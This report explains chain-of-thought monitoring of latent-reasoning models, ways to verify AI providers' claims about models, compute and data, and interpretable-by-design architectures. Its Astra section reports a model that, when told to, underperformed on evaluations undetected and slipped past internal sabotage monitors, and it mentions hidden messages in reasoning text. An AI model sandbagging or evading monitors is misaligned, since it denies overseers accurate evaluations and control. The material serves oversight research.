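Depth measures only how much a model could do without text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to test whether monitoring becomes less effective. One answers directly, one writes out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, use latent reasoning. CODI learns to match the internal state that written reasoning would have produced just before the answer. SIM-CoT also has a decoder that learns to reconstruct one written step from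 each latent state.

The researchers gave each model a question twice, once with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020". They counted the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match. A monitor was given only the run with the hint and had to determine whether the model had relied on it. The researchers used correct hints because a model would rarely reach a given wrong answer by itself, so the monitor could have detected reliance on a wrong hint from the answer alone.

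At first, some models didn't use the hints. CODI's accuracy on mathematics even fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when it received one. The researchers therefore fine-tuned all four to exploit hints, with these final accuracies:

| Model | Mathematics, no hint | Mathematics, hint | Common-sense questions, no hint | Common-sense questions, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25.3% | 99.6% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
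| Written reasoning | 59.5% | 98.6% | 63.2% | 95.5% |
| CODI | 54.4% | 94.5% | 65.8% | 96.3% |
| SIM-CoT | 54.5% | 93.4% | 63.4% | 98.8% |

The monitors were language models trained to read text, and probes trained on the activations at the answer. For the latent models, the researchers also used the logit lens to turn the hidden states into text. The next table shows the average AUROC on new datasets that the monitors had not trained on:

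| Model | Mathematics: output text | Mathematics: decoded states | Mathematics: probe | Questions: output text | Questions: decoded states | Questions: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.87 | – | 0.90 | 0.67 | – | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.89 | – | 0.91 | 0.64 | – | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

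Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether reasoning was written or latent. In mathematics, a probe on a latent model did nearly as well as a monitor reading written reasoning. Decoding the latent states helped most on the dataset used for training, where it raised the AUROC of both latent models from about 0.81 to 0.89, but most of this gain disappeared on new problems.

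The decoders' output also varied by task. For mathematics, the decoded states often contained numbers from the correct calculation, mixed with noise. For common-sense questions, SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every state.

These results are weak evidence that latent reasoning is safe to monitor. The model that answered directly had no reasoning to inspect, yet a probe on it reached 0.90 in mathematics, so much of the signal must be available at the answer. Copying a hint also doesn't require a long calculation. The bottleneck argument is about tasks that a model can't complete in one pass. This experiment doesn't test whether a probe could reveal a plan developed over thousands of latent steps. A probe also needs labelled examples, whereas a Qwen model with no special training reached 0.87 in mathematics by reading the written reasoning.

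### When readable reasoning isn't enough

In this experiment, the model often did not get its answer from its written reasoning. When the explicit model relied on a hint in mathematics, its answer contradicted its last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. These contradictions made its reliance on hints easy to detect. On common-sense questions, where many arguments can support an answer, the corresponding figures were 26% and 7%, so the text gave a monitor much less evidence.

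Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish two easily confused properties of reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a monitor can use it to detect a particular behaviour better than a simple baseline can. They tested each property with open-weight reasoning models.

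In the first study, a model with 14 billion weights analysed code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability and removed it. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning step had some connection to the answer. But a jury of three OpenAI models, which saw the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, graded 42% of the analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by always choosing the most common grade.

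One analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character, but the jury accepted it. The jury could read the text but couldn't judge the technical argument. This doesn't mean it would miss a stated intention to deceive, since spotting one is a different task from checking correctness.

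In the second study, the model received hints attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly separated answers that had changed from those that hadn't, but so did a rule based only on the final answer. Seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the reasoning was faithful, or even that reading it had helped.

Training can make written reasoning less informative without any change to the architecture. Researchers have trained models to do in a single pass several steps that they would otherwise write out, which shortens the text but leaves the maximum depth the same. Reinforcement learning can also garble a chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues leave such changes out of their measure so that developers can calculate it before training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a transformer can in principle hide a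 message that no monitor could detect in ordinary-looking text. The standard design limits how much reasoning can bypass the text, but it doesn't ensure that the text is honest or clear.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported on 3 September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability across most output lengths.

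Most of these findings come from tests in which people told the model to hide something. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company saw no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning, and suggested that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This would fit the bottleneck argument, since a model can do such tasks without writing much.

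The overview doesn't attribute the decline to Astra's architecture. That explanation spread after the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses looped layers. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers were alarmed, and that OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a statement in which Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes.

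If his comparison is accurate and "depth" has its usual meaning, it rules out open-ended latent reasoning but not a substantial increase in depth over Sol. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's earlier models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those earlier models. They say the cause of the decline is unclear, but they consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor.

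Astra's greater control over its chain of thought might reflect its size or a change in how OpenAI trained it, whether or not loops contribute. In earlier experiments, OpenAI found that larger models had somewhat more of this control, while longer thinking and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one open model, the control score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to train a looped and an unlooped model in the same way and test the same monitors on both.

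## Does a common architecture help outsiders verify claims?

Verifying a claim means checking it with evidence that doesn't depend on the claimant's word. Outsiders have to take Jakub Pachocki's word for the depth of Astra's computation. Most of the claims by AI companies that somebody might want to verify concern which model is running, how much computation trained it, what data it learned from, or how it behaves.

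| Claim | What a verifier needs | What a shared design contributes |
|---|---|---|
| "This reply came from model X" | The weights of X and the details of the request, or a cryptographic proof | Existing software for rerunning the model, and existing proof components |
| "Training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations" | The number of training tokens and the operations per token | A known formula for the operations per token |
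| "The model never saw these texts" | Records of the whole training run, back to the random starting weights | Very little |
| "The model will never do Y" | A precise definition of Y, and a mathematical proof | Reusable methods, but no proof for a particular model |

### Rerunning a reply

A company that hosts a model can save money by serving a smaller model than it advertises, or by quantising the weights (rounding them to fewer bits). Faults can also change what users get. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being selected and went unnoticed for weeks.

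The most direct check is to run the same model again and compare the outputs. An exact match is unlikely because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. The order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different responses, even though it always picked the most likely token.

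Their method, Token-DiFR, therefore measures how far a reply departs from what the declared model would have written:

1. The provider declares the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed from which its software generates random numbers.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the token scores at every position, which is faster than generating the reply again.
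3. Sampling software adds a random number to each token's score and selects the highest total. The verifier uses the seed to reproduce these numbers and find the token that should have won.
4. If the provider returned a different token, the verifier calculates how far its total falls short.
5. The verifier averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on trusted hardware.

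Let ℓ be a token's score, *g* its random number, and *T* the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Then

shortfall = (ℓ_best + *T* · *g*_best) − (ℓ_returned + *T* · *g*_returned)

Suppose *T* = 1 and the verifier's totals are 3.20 + 0.41 = 3.61 for "has" and 2.90 + 0.70 = 3.60 for "had". If the provider returned "had", the shortfall is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned a token with a total of 1.30, the shortfall is 2.31, which rounding is much less likely to explain.

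In tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. The method detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. Subtler changes, such as storing keys and values in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Without the shared seed, a verifier can check only whether the tokens are plausible on average, and a dishonest provider can adjust the temperature until they are. This adjustment made a simpler test barely better than guessing but had little effect on Token-DiFR.

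The method worked less well on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts. When the honest runs came from two kinds of NVIDIA chip, the average shortfall didn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, though it did when the provider and verifier used the same chips and software. In some mixtures of experts, routing depends partly on which other requests the server is processing, which could add noise. But the researchers tested only one such model, so they can't show that its design caused the noise.

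Two servers running the same weights and architecture can also give measurably different results if their software differs. Running this model through Hugging Face's code instead of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, caused deviations about as large as those from storing keys and values in 8 bits. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) also measured how the same model's outputs diverge from one program to another.

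A provider can make the check more sensitive by sending some of the model's activations with each reply. Karvonen and colleagues describe an earlier method, TOPLOC, which sends the 128 largest activations from the final layer. They report that TOPLOC misses small deviations such as quantisation because it uses a single threshold for all models, but its data worked well in their tests once they calibrated a threshold for each model. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection and detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. *VeriLLM* (2025) compared a Qwen model's activations on an Apple chip and an NVIDIA chip, and found the differences small enough to tell apart from those caused by quantisation.

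Activations show that the declared model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a smaller model write the reply and then run the declared model over it once, though running the larger model would cancel much of the cost saving.

A more radical solution is to remove rounding differences. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces ordinary arithmetic with exact calculations on whole numbers, so the output doesn't depend on which machine performs each operation.

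A shared architecture makes these checks easier to set up. Token-DiFR works with unmodified vLLM, which already runs many open models, whereas a new kind of layer would first need a trusted implementation to serve as the reference. Even with the right software, a verifier still needs the model's weights to rerun it.

### When the weights are secret

Customers of a closed model don't have its weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that they also lack the sampling seed and the full context, which may include a hidden system prompt and hidden reasoning. Outside auditors usually see only the same fixed interface as other users, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). They therefore have to judge the model by the text it produces.

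Such tests can still catch a reseller that substitutes another model. *KBF* (2026) looks for questions that the official service answers consistently and, where useful, a cheaper model answers differently. It then puts them to the suspect service. Across 16 services, it detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. However, the test can't check the developer when the developer's own service is the reference.

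Partial substitution is harder to detect. When a provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, the test in *API-TAIL* (2026) detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. Honest providers differ because they choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, often without documenting them.

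*AgentProv* (2026) found that such instructions can cause text-based tests to flag honest providers for substituting models. Its method instead compares how models use tools, and it distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs evaluated.

These tests compare behaviour, so they work on models of any design but can't check a claim about the design itself, such as how many times Astra runs its layers.

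### Cryptographic proofs of a reply

Cryptography lets outsiders check a reply without seeing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that would almost certainly differ for any other weights. It then sends a reply with a proof that the committed weights produce that text from that prompt. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

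A simple example shows how someone can check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose a provider multiplies two square matrices *W* and *X*, each with *n* rows, and reports the result *Y*. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random row of numbers *r* and test whether

*r* · *Y* = (*r* · *W*) · *X*

This check takes 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 4,096, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion. If any entry of *Y* is wrong, the two sides will almost never be equal for a random *r*. Real proof systems use more complex random checks and add commitments so that the verifier doesn't need *W*.

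A transformer also contains operations that aren't matrix multiplications, such as normalisation and softmax. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) handles many of these with lookup tables, by proving that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. Each kind of operation needs its own component in the proof system.

A badly designed component can let a provider cheat. Sable works with remainders after division by a prime number of about 2.13 billion, so it treats 5 and that prime plus 5 as the same number unless the component limits the size of the numbers. Extending Sable from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 required an extra normalisation step and a router for the experts, each with its own limits. With slightly looser limits, the verifier would have accepted two forgeries that Solberg constructed, one of which changed every token a small test model generated.

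The main protocol stayed the same, and Solberg expects other architectures to need different components but not a new protocol. A shared design therefore saves work on writing and checking components, which a specialist does once per design.

Uniformity within a model helps as well. *NANOZK* proves each transformer layer separately. Sable records the proving routine for one middle layer and replays it for the others. In an earlier version, this cut the time for 64 layers from 133 to 106 seconds. A model that mixes several kinds of layer would need a separate recording for each kind.

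The table compares Sable with FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic. The FlashProve time comes from *Maverick* (2026). The two systems ran on different chips and covered different amounts of text, so their times aren't directly comparable.

| System | Model | One proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, dense | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
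| Sable | Qwen3-32B, dense | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, mixture of experts | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, mixture of experts | The next token after 1,024 | 58.8 s | Yes |

For Qwen2.5-32B, generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the reply on the same system. At public prices, the proof in the first row costs 6.4 cents. An auditor could afford that for a sample of replies, but a provider might not want to pay it for every reply. FlashProve is faster when it processes requests in batches. Solberg puts its rate at about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24, or roughly nine seconds per 1,024-token window.

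New designs can make verification slower or faster. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, uses only about 3 billion weights per token, roughly a tenth as many as Qwen2.5-32B, but its proof takes almost as long. Mixtures of experts don't have to be this slow to verify, since Solberg calculates that FlashProve needs 6 to 11 times less time per active weight and token on its own mixture of experts. Other changes could make verification faster. Full attention accounts for about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens, and restricting most layers to a sliding window would remove most of the attention scores. The older standard design may therefore be one of the slower ones to verify on long texts.

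### What the proofs leave out

Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof applies to what users receive only if the provider serves the whole-number version, with some loss of accuracy.

Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models. FlashProve avoids this leak, but by default it proves only that one token was the most likely choice, and it doesn't check random sampling.

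Song proposes proving random samples of the original computation instead of a whole-number version of all of it. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that *k* samples all miss it is

chance of escape = (1 − σ)ᵏ

A dishonest provider could privately prepare many versions of a proof and send one whose samples miss the faults. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. But this guarantee does not cover a provider that skips just under half of the work. Lowering σ to 0.1 requires 691 samples for the same protection, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

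Song, an independent researcher, has demonstrated the whole-response proof on small models, taking 450 seconds for one with 0.6 billion weights. The system aims to hide the number of layers and whether the model uses experts, but the current version makes some of the model's dimensions public and leaves hiding the type of architecture to later work. A common design could reduce the need for secrecy here, because a developer reveals little by disclosing a layer plan that everyone uses.

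Verification adds less work for the server if the customer does some of the checking. In *Maverick*, the customer's computer checks the server's matrix multiplications using precomputed summaries of the weights, and the server does nothing beyond ordinary inference. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the customer stores 3.3 GB.

### Estimating the compute behind a model

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common estimate for a dense transformer is

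training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the network performs two operations per weight: it multiplies the weight by an activation and adds the result to a sum. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula therefore assumes that every token uses every weight exactly once.

Inkling 2 Mini breaks this assumption in two ways. Its router selects 8 of 128 experts in each layer, and its loop uses the middle 12 layers three times. Raschka lists 26.4 billion weights in total and 3.4 billion different weights active per token. Counting repeated use, each token involves 5.4 billion weight activations. The next table applies the formula to an invented training run of 70 trillion tokens:

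| What "parameters" counts | Billions | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 26.4 | 1.11 × 10²⁵ |
| Different weights active per token | 3.4 | 1.43 × 10²⁴ |
| Weight activations per token | 5.4 | 2.27 × 10²⁴ |

The last row gives the best of the three estimates. Using all the weights overstates the compute by a factor of about 4.9 and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Using the distinct active weights understates it by a factor of about 1.6.

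Even the best estimate omits attention's comparisons between tokens, which don't involve weights and add up in long texts. During reinforcement learning, a model also generates text, which takes only about two operations per weight for each token. The finished design may also differ from the one used for most of the training. Z.ai added the loop in GLM-5.4 to a model it had already trained, so counting the second pass for every token would overstate the total.

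A standard dense architecture makes the operations per token easy to calculate, but a verifier can't work out the number of training tokens from it. A model trained on 70 trillion tokens can have the same architecture as one trained on 7 trillion. To check the token count, a verifier needs training logs and independent evidence that the logs are complete, such as data centre records.

### Proving what a model learned from

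A common architecture helps even less in verifying claims about training data. The German-English model shares its layer plan with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, but outsiders can't tell from that plan what data either model was trained on.

In principle, a developer could commit to its data and to successive versions of the weights, then prove that each version results from training the previous one on a particular batch of text. To prove that a model was never trained on a certain book, the developer would have to cover every step from the random starting weights onward, because a proof of only the later steps couldn't rule out earlier training on the book.

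*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. Proving the operations it covers took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a test of 512 tokens. The German-English model trained on 26.68 trillion tokens, about 52 billion times as many, so a verifier could check only a small sample of such a run. Sampling can show that the records are mostly accurate, but it would probably miss a single book.

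### Why behaviour is hard to prove

Proofs of inference can support some claims about behaviour. A provider could prove that the committed model gave certain answers on a test, and anyone could then confirm its score. But the proof covers only the test's inputs, which might not include a hidden trigger such as the year 2024 in the vulnerable-code experiment.

A formal proof of behaviour covers every input in some range. The three-unit network from the beginning of this report shows how this works. Its output is

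2 · ReLU(*p*) + 5 · ReLU(*q*) − ReLU(*p* − *q*)

Suppose someone claims that the output is never negative when *p* and *q* lie between 0 and 3. A quick way to check this is to find the range of each term separately. The first two terms are at least 0 and the last subtracts at most 3, so the output is at least −3, which isn't enough to prove the claim.

Treating the two states of the third unit separately gives a better result. If *p* is at most *q*, the unit is off and the output is 2*p* + 5*q*. If *p* is larger, the output is 2*p* + 5*q* − (*p* − *q*) = *p* + 6*q*. Neither output can be negative, so the claim is true.

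In this example, one uncertain unit required two cases. Forty such units can require 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, and a large language model can have more than a million neurons. Better methods avoid many of the cases by using approximate limits, but these limits tend to become looser from layer to layer until they prove nothing useful. Attention makes proofs harder because it multiplies activations by one another. Exhaustive proofs therefore remain practical only for small networks or very limited claims.

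A verifier also needs a mathematical statement of what to prove. "The output is never negative" is precise, but no one has a formula for "the model never deceives its user". A common architecture would let researchers reuse methods for calculating limits on the output of each kind of layer. But each proof would apply to only one set of weights, so fine-tuning could invalidate it.

### What auditors and regulators receive

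Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models have to keep, with an exemption for some open-source models. This documentation includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the type and origin of its training data, and the computational resources used to train it. Regulators can request the documentation, but the public doesn't receive it.

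A regulator couldn't tell from Inkling 2 Mini's parameter count how often each weight runs. The architecture description would have to include the routing and the loop. Even a complete description would still be the developer's claim, but the Act also lets the European Commission request access to a model to evaluate it.

Once a model is in use, outsiders depend on what its provider's interface offers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use. The review examines three providers in detail and Amazon's service more briefly, using documentation saved in May 2026. Some of the differences are considerable:

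| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Full text, a summary or only a signature | A summary | A signature through the API, full text in Google's own console |
| Cryptographic signatures on reasoning or tool calls | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filtering of harmful output | On Anthropic's servers, under its usage policy | A separate service that customers can call | Categories with adjustable thresholds |
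| Which experts processed a request | Not available | Not available | Not available |

The signatures let a provider confirm that nobody has altered its model's reasoning between two requests, but they don't let an outsider verify which weights produced it. None of the providers offers zero-knowledge proofs of inference, and none cryptographically signs its evaluation results.

These differences result from decisions about safety, commerce and secrecy, so a shared architecture wouldn't remove them. An auditor who wants comparable evidence would gain more from a common interface.

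Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 mechanisms already have commercial technology in production, but most of them depend on the provider's cooperation. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 as inadequate, and none as adequate, against a state that runs a model on its own hardware and wants to deceive outsiders. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed with five.

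Embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company, could avoid several of these obstacles. They could rerun replies without taking the weights off the company's computers, and use the same chips and software to keep numerical differences small. They could also compare training logs with the company's declared compute. But they would need to establish that the company serves customers with the weights they test. A published commitment would help, as would rerunning replies they had collected anonymously from the public service.

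A familiar architecture saves an embedded evaluator some time in learning the system and preparing a reference copy, but it saves an outside auditor of a closed model almost nothing, because the auditor still lacks the weights, seeds and logs. Regulators who want verifiable claims would probably achieve more by requiring a reference implementation, seeds for sampled replies and commitments to the weights than by requiring every developer to use the same layers.

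## Would an architecture designed for inspection be a better standard?

Developers adopted the transformer because it trains reliably and runs well on existing chips, not because it is easy to understand. The industry could instead standardise on a design chosen for transparency, even if it performed somewhat worse. Sharkey and colleagues trace this approach, called interpretability by design, back to small models such as decision trees, whose rules a person can read. Barez and colleagues cover five ways of applying it to modern networks, three of which make the weights, features or attention sparse, meaning mostly zero.

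Sparsity addresses a basic difficulty with ordinary language models. Their neurons are usually polysemantic, meaning that one neuron might respond to legal terms, Korean text and the ends of lists. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons spreads each feature over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features. A label such as "legal terms" then describes at best part of what a neuron responds to.

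### SoLU, an early attempt

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to read by changing a single operation. They replaced the non-linear function in the feed-forward block with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which multiplies each number by its softmax weight:

SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · softmax(*x*)ᵢ

For the inputs (4, 1, 1), the outputs are about (3.64, 0.05, 0.05), so the large number keeps most of its value. For (3, 3, 3), the outputs are only (1, 1, 1). This discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons.

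*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that SoLU increased the share of neurons that respond to a single recognisable concept, without making the model worse at predicting text. However, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) notes that smaller activations can hide a neuron's responses to other concepts without eliminating them. A large weight in the next matrix can amplify an activation as small as 0.05. An inspector who labels neurons by their strongest activations could therefore find SoLU neurons easy to interpret but miss the information in their weak activations.

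### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers made a more drastic change in November 2025. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Their method has two stages, training a sparse model and then isolating the circuit for a particular task:

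1. Train a transformer similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each update, keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero.
2. Start with all the weights in use and gradually reduce how many may remain. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 does.
3. Choose a simple task with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.
4. Give every neuron, every attention channel and every point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream an on-off switch. Parts that are off keep their average activation, so they carry no information about the input.
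5. Train the switches to solve the task with as few parts as possible.
6. Switch off only the parts that remain, and check that the full model now fails at the task.

Across 20 tasks, the resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. There, the copied value raises the score of the matching mark.

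A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and the model writes two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would lower the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a small diagram would be, because they predicted a failure that they hadn't used to find the circuit.

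Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, which are more transparent, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same capability, for both training and use. At that rate, a sparse model that matched one trained for $1 million would cost between $100 million and $1 billion to train. The researchers also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to be as capable as the leading models.

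### Do small circuits describe the model?

Follow-up work in 2026 supports part of the case for weight sparsity. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether single weights have a describable purpose. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then checked the rule on ten new samples of text. The table shows the share of non-zero weights whose rules held up:

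| Model | Share of non-zero weights |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 15.0% |
| A sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps by this measure. But about 85% of the non-zero weights sampled in OpenAI's model still had no short, reliable description, even though the model is tiny by commercial standards.

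In a second follow-up, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the same pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a man had to continue with "is" and one about a woman with "when". That circuit had only about 30 parts and was more than 95% accurate. The method might therefore also produce a plausible but wrong explanation of how a model does a real task.

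Drori found such errors on a real task. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model has to continue with "him". All the sentences used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. Many of the circuits apparently did this, since they failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have worked differently.

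These results are evidence against the pruning method, and Drori says they have little bearing on sparse training itself. They may also overstate the problem in OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set the inactive parts to zero instead of to their average values. Using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but a circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 parts. The lesson for an overseer is that a design can produce short explanations that are untrue.

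### Sparse neurons, experts and chosen concepts

Korznikov and colleagues keep ordinary weights and restrict how many neurons can be active. Each feed-forward block in their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, and for each token only the eight with the largest activations keep their values. The others become exactly zero, so they can't carry hidden features as weak SoLU activations can.

To measure readability, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe what activates a neuron and then use the description to sort new examples. It sorted 86.6% correctly for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Guessing would give 50%. They also extracted circuits for 15 more prompts. In 14 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to give the right word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12 neurons.

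The ordinary model needed only 1,024 neurons per block, an eighth as many. The researchers fitted a formula to 35 such models and estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight requires a block about 2.3 times as wide. That would be much less overhead than weight sparsity adds, but all 35 models are tiny and were trained only on children's stories. The method also leaves the attention heads unchanged, so it makes only part of the network easier to read.

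Developers adopted mixtures of experts to save computation. Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that the active units remain polysemantic, but Gao and colleagues think combining experts with sparse weights could help with both efficiency and readability.

Concept bottleneck models, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the designs still under study, first estimate a set of concepts that people have chosen, then calculate an answer from those estimates alone. When Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, their models graded knee X-rays about as accurately as ordinary networks, using concepts such as bone spurs that a doctor could check and correct. Choosing the concepts is much harder for a general language model. Networks may also need concepts that nobody would have thought to include. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer whose method for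 modular addition researchers understood only in retrospect.

### The argument from lock-in

Supporters of a transparent standard have a reason to act early, because every chip, program and inspection tool built for the current design makes that design easier to use and harder to replace. A more transparent design could fail to be adopted even if it would have been the better choice at the start.

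NVIDIA's H100 chip has special units that multiply dense blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations per second. Gao and colleagues point out that scattered zeros usually prevent a program from using these units, and the rest of the chip reaches only about 60 trillion. Software can also put unusual designs at a disadvantage. Some leaderboards and company systems block any model that needs its own code, so a developer may lose users before anyone has assessed the design.

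But lock-in explains only part of why weight-sparse models are less efficient. A chip designed for them would still have to move each weight separately to where it is needed, which takes up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that sparse models can't match the efficiency of dense ones on any hardware. The lock-in argument is stronger for designs like Korznikov and colleagues', which might become more efficient if engineers wrote better software for them.

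Opponents of a change can reply that a stable design gives inspection methods time to mature. Some recent results support them. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary language models describe circuits as sparsely as SAE features do. If so, the existing design is more readable than many researchers assumed, and inspectors may sometimes not need a separate dictionary.

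It may also be possible to add sparse connections after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix *W* by the product of two mostly empty ones:

*W* ≈ *A* · *B*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. An inspector can switch these units off one at a time, much as in a weight-sparse model. The method needed less than 1% of the data used to train a transcoder of equal accuracy, and its circuits generally had fewer connections. It worked on a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, but only for one matrix at a time. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices together only in GPT-2 Small, where they had to train the remaining values further to stop errors from accumulating.

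Nearly every design contains weight matrices, so a method that needs only those may still work after a change of architecture. Such a method therefore supports the case for a stable target less than it first appears to.

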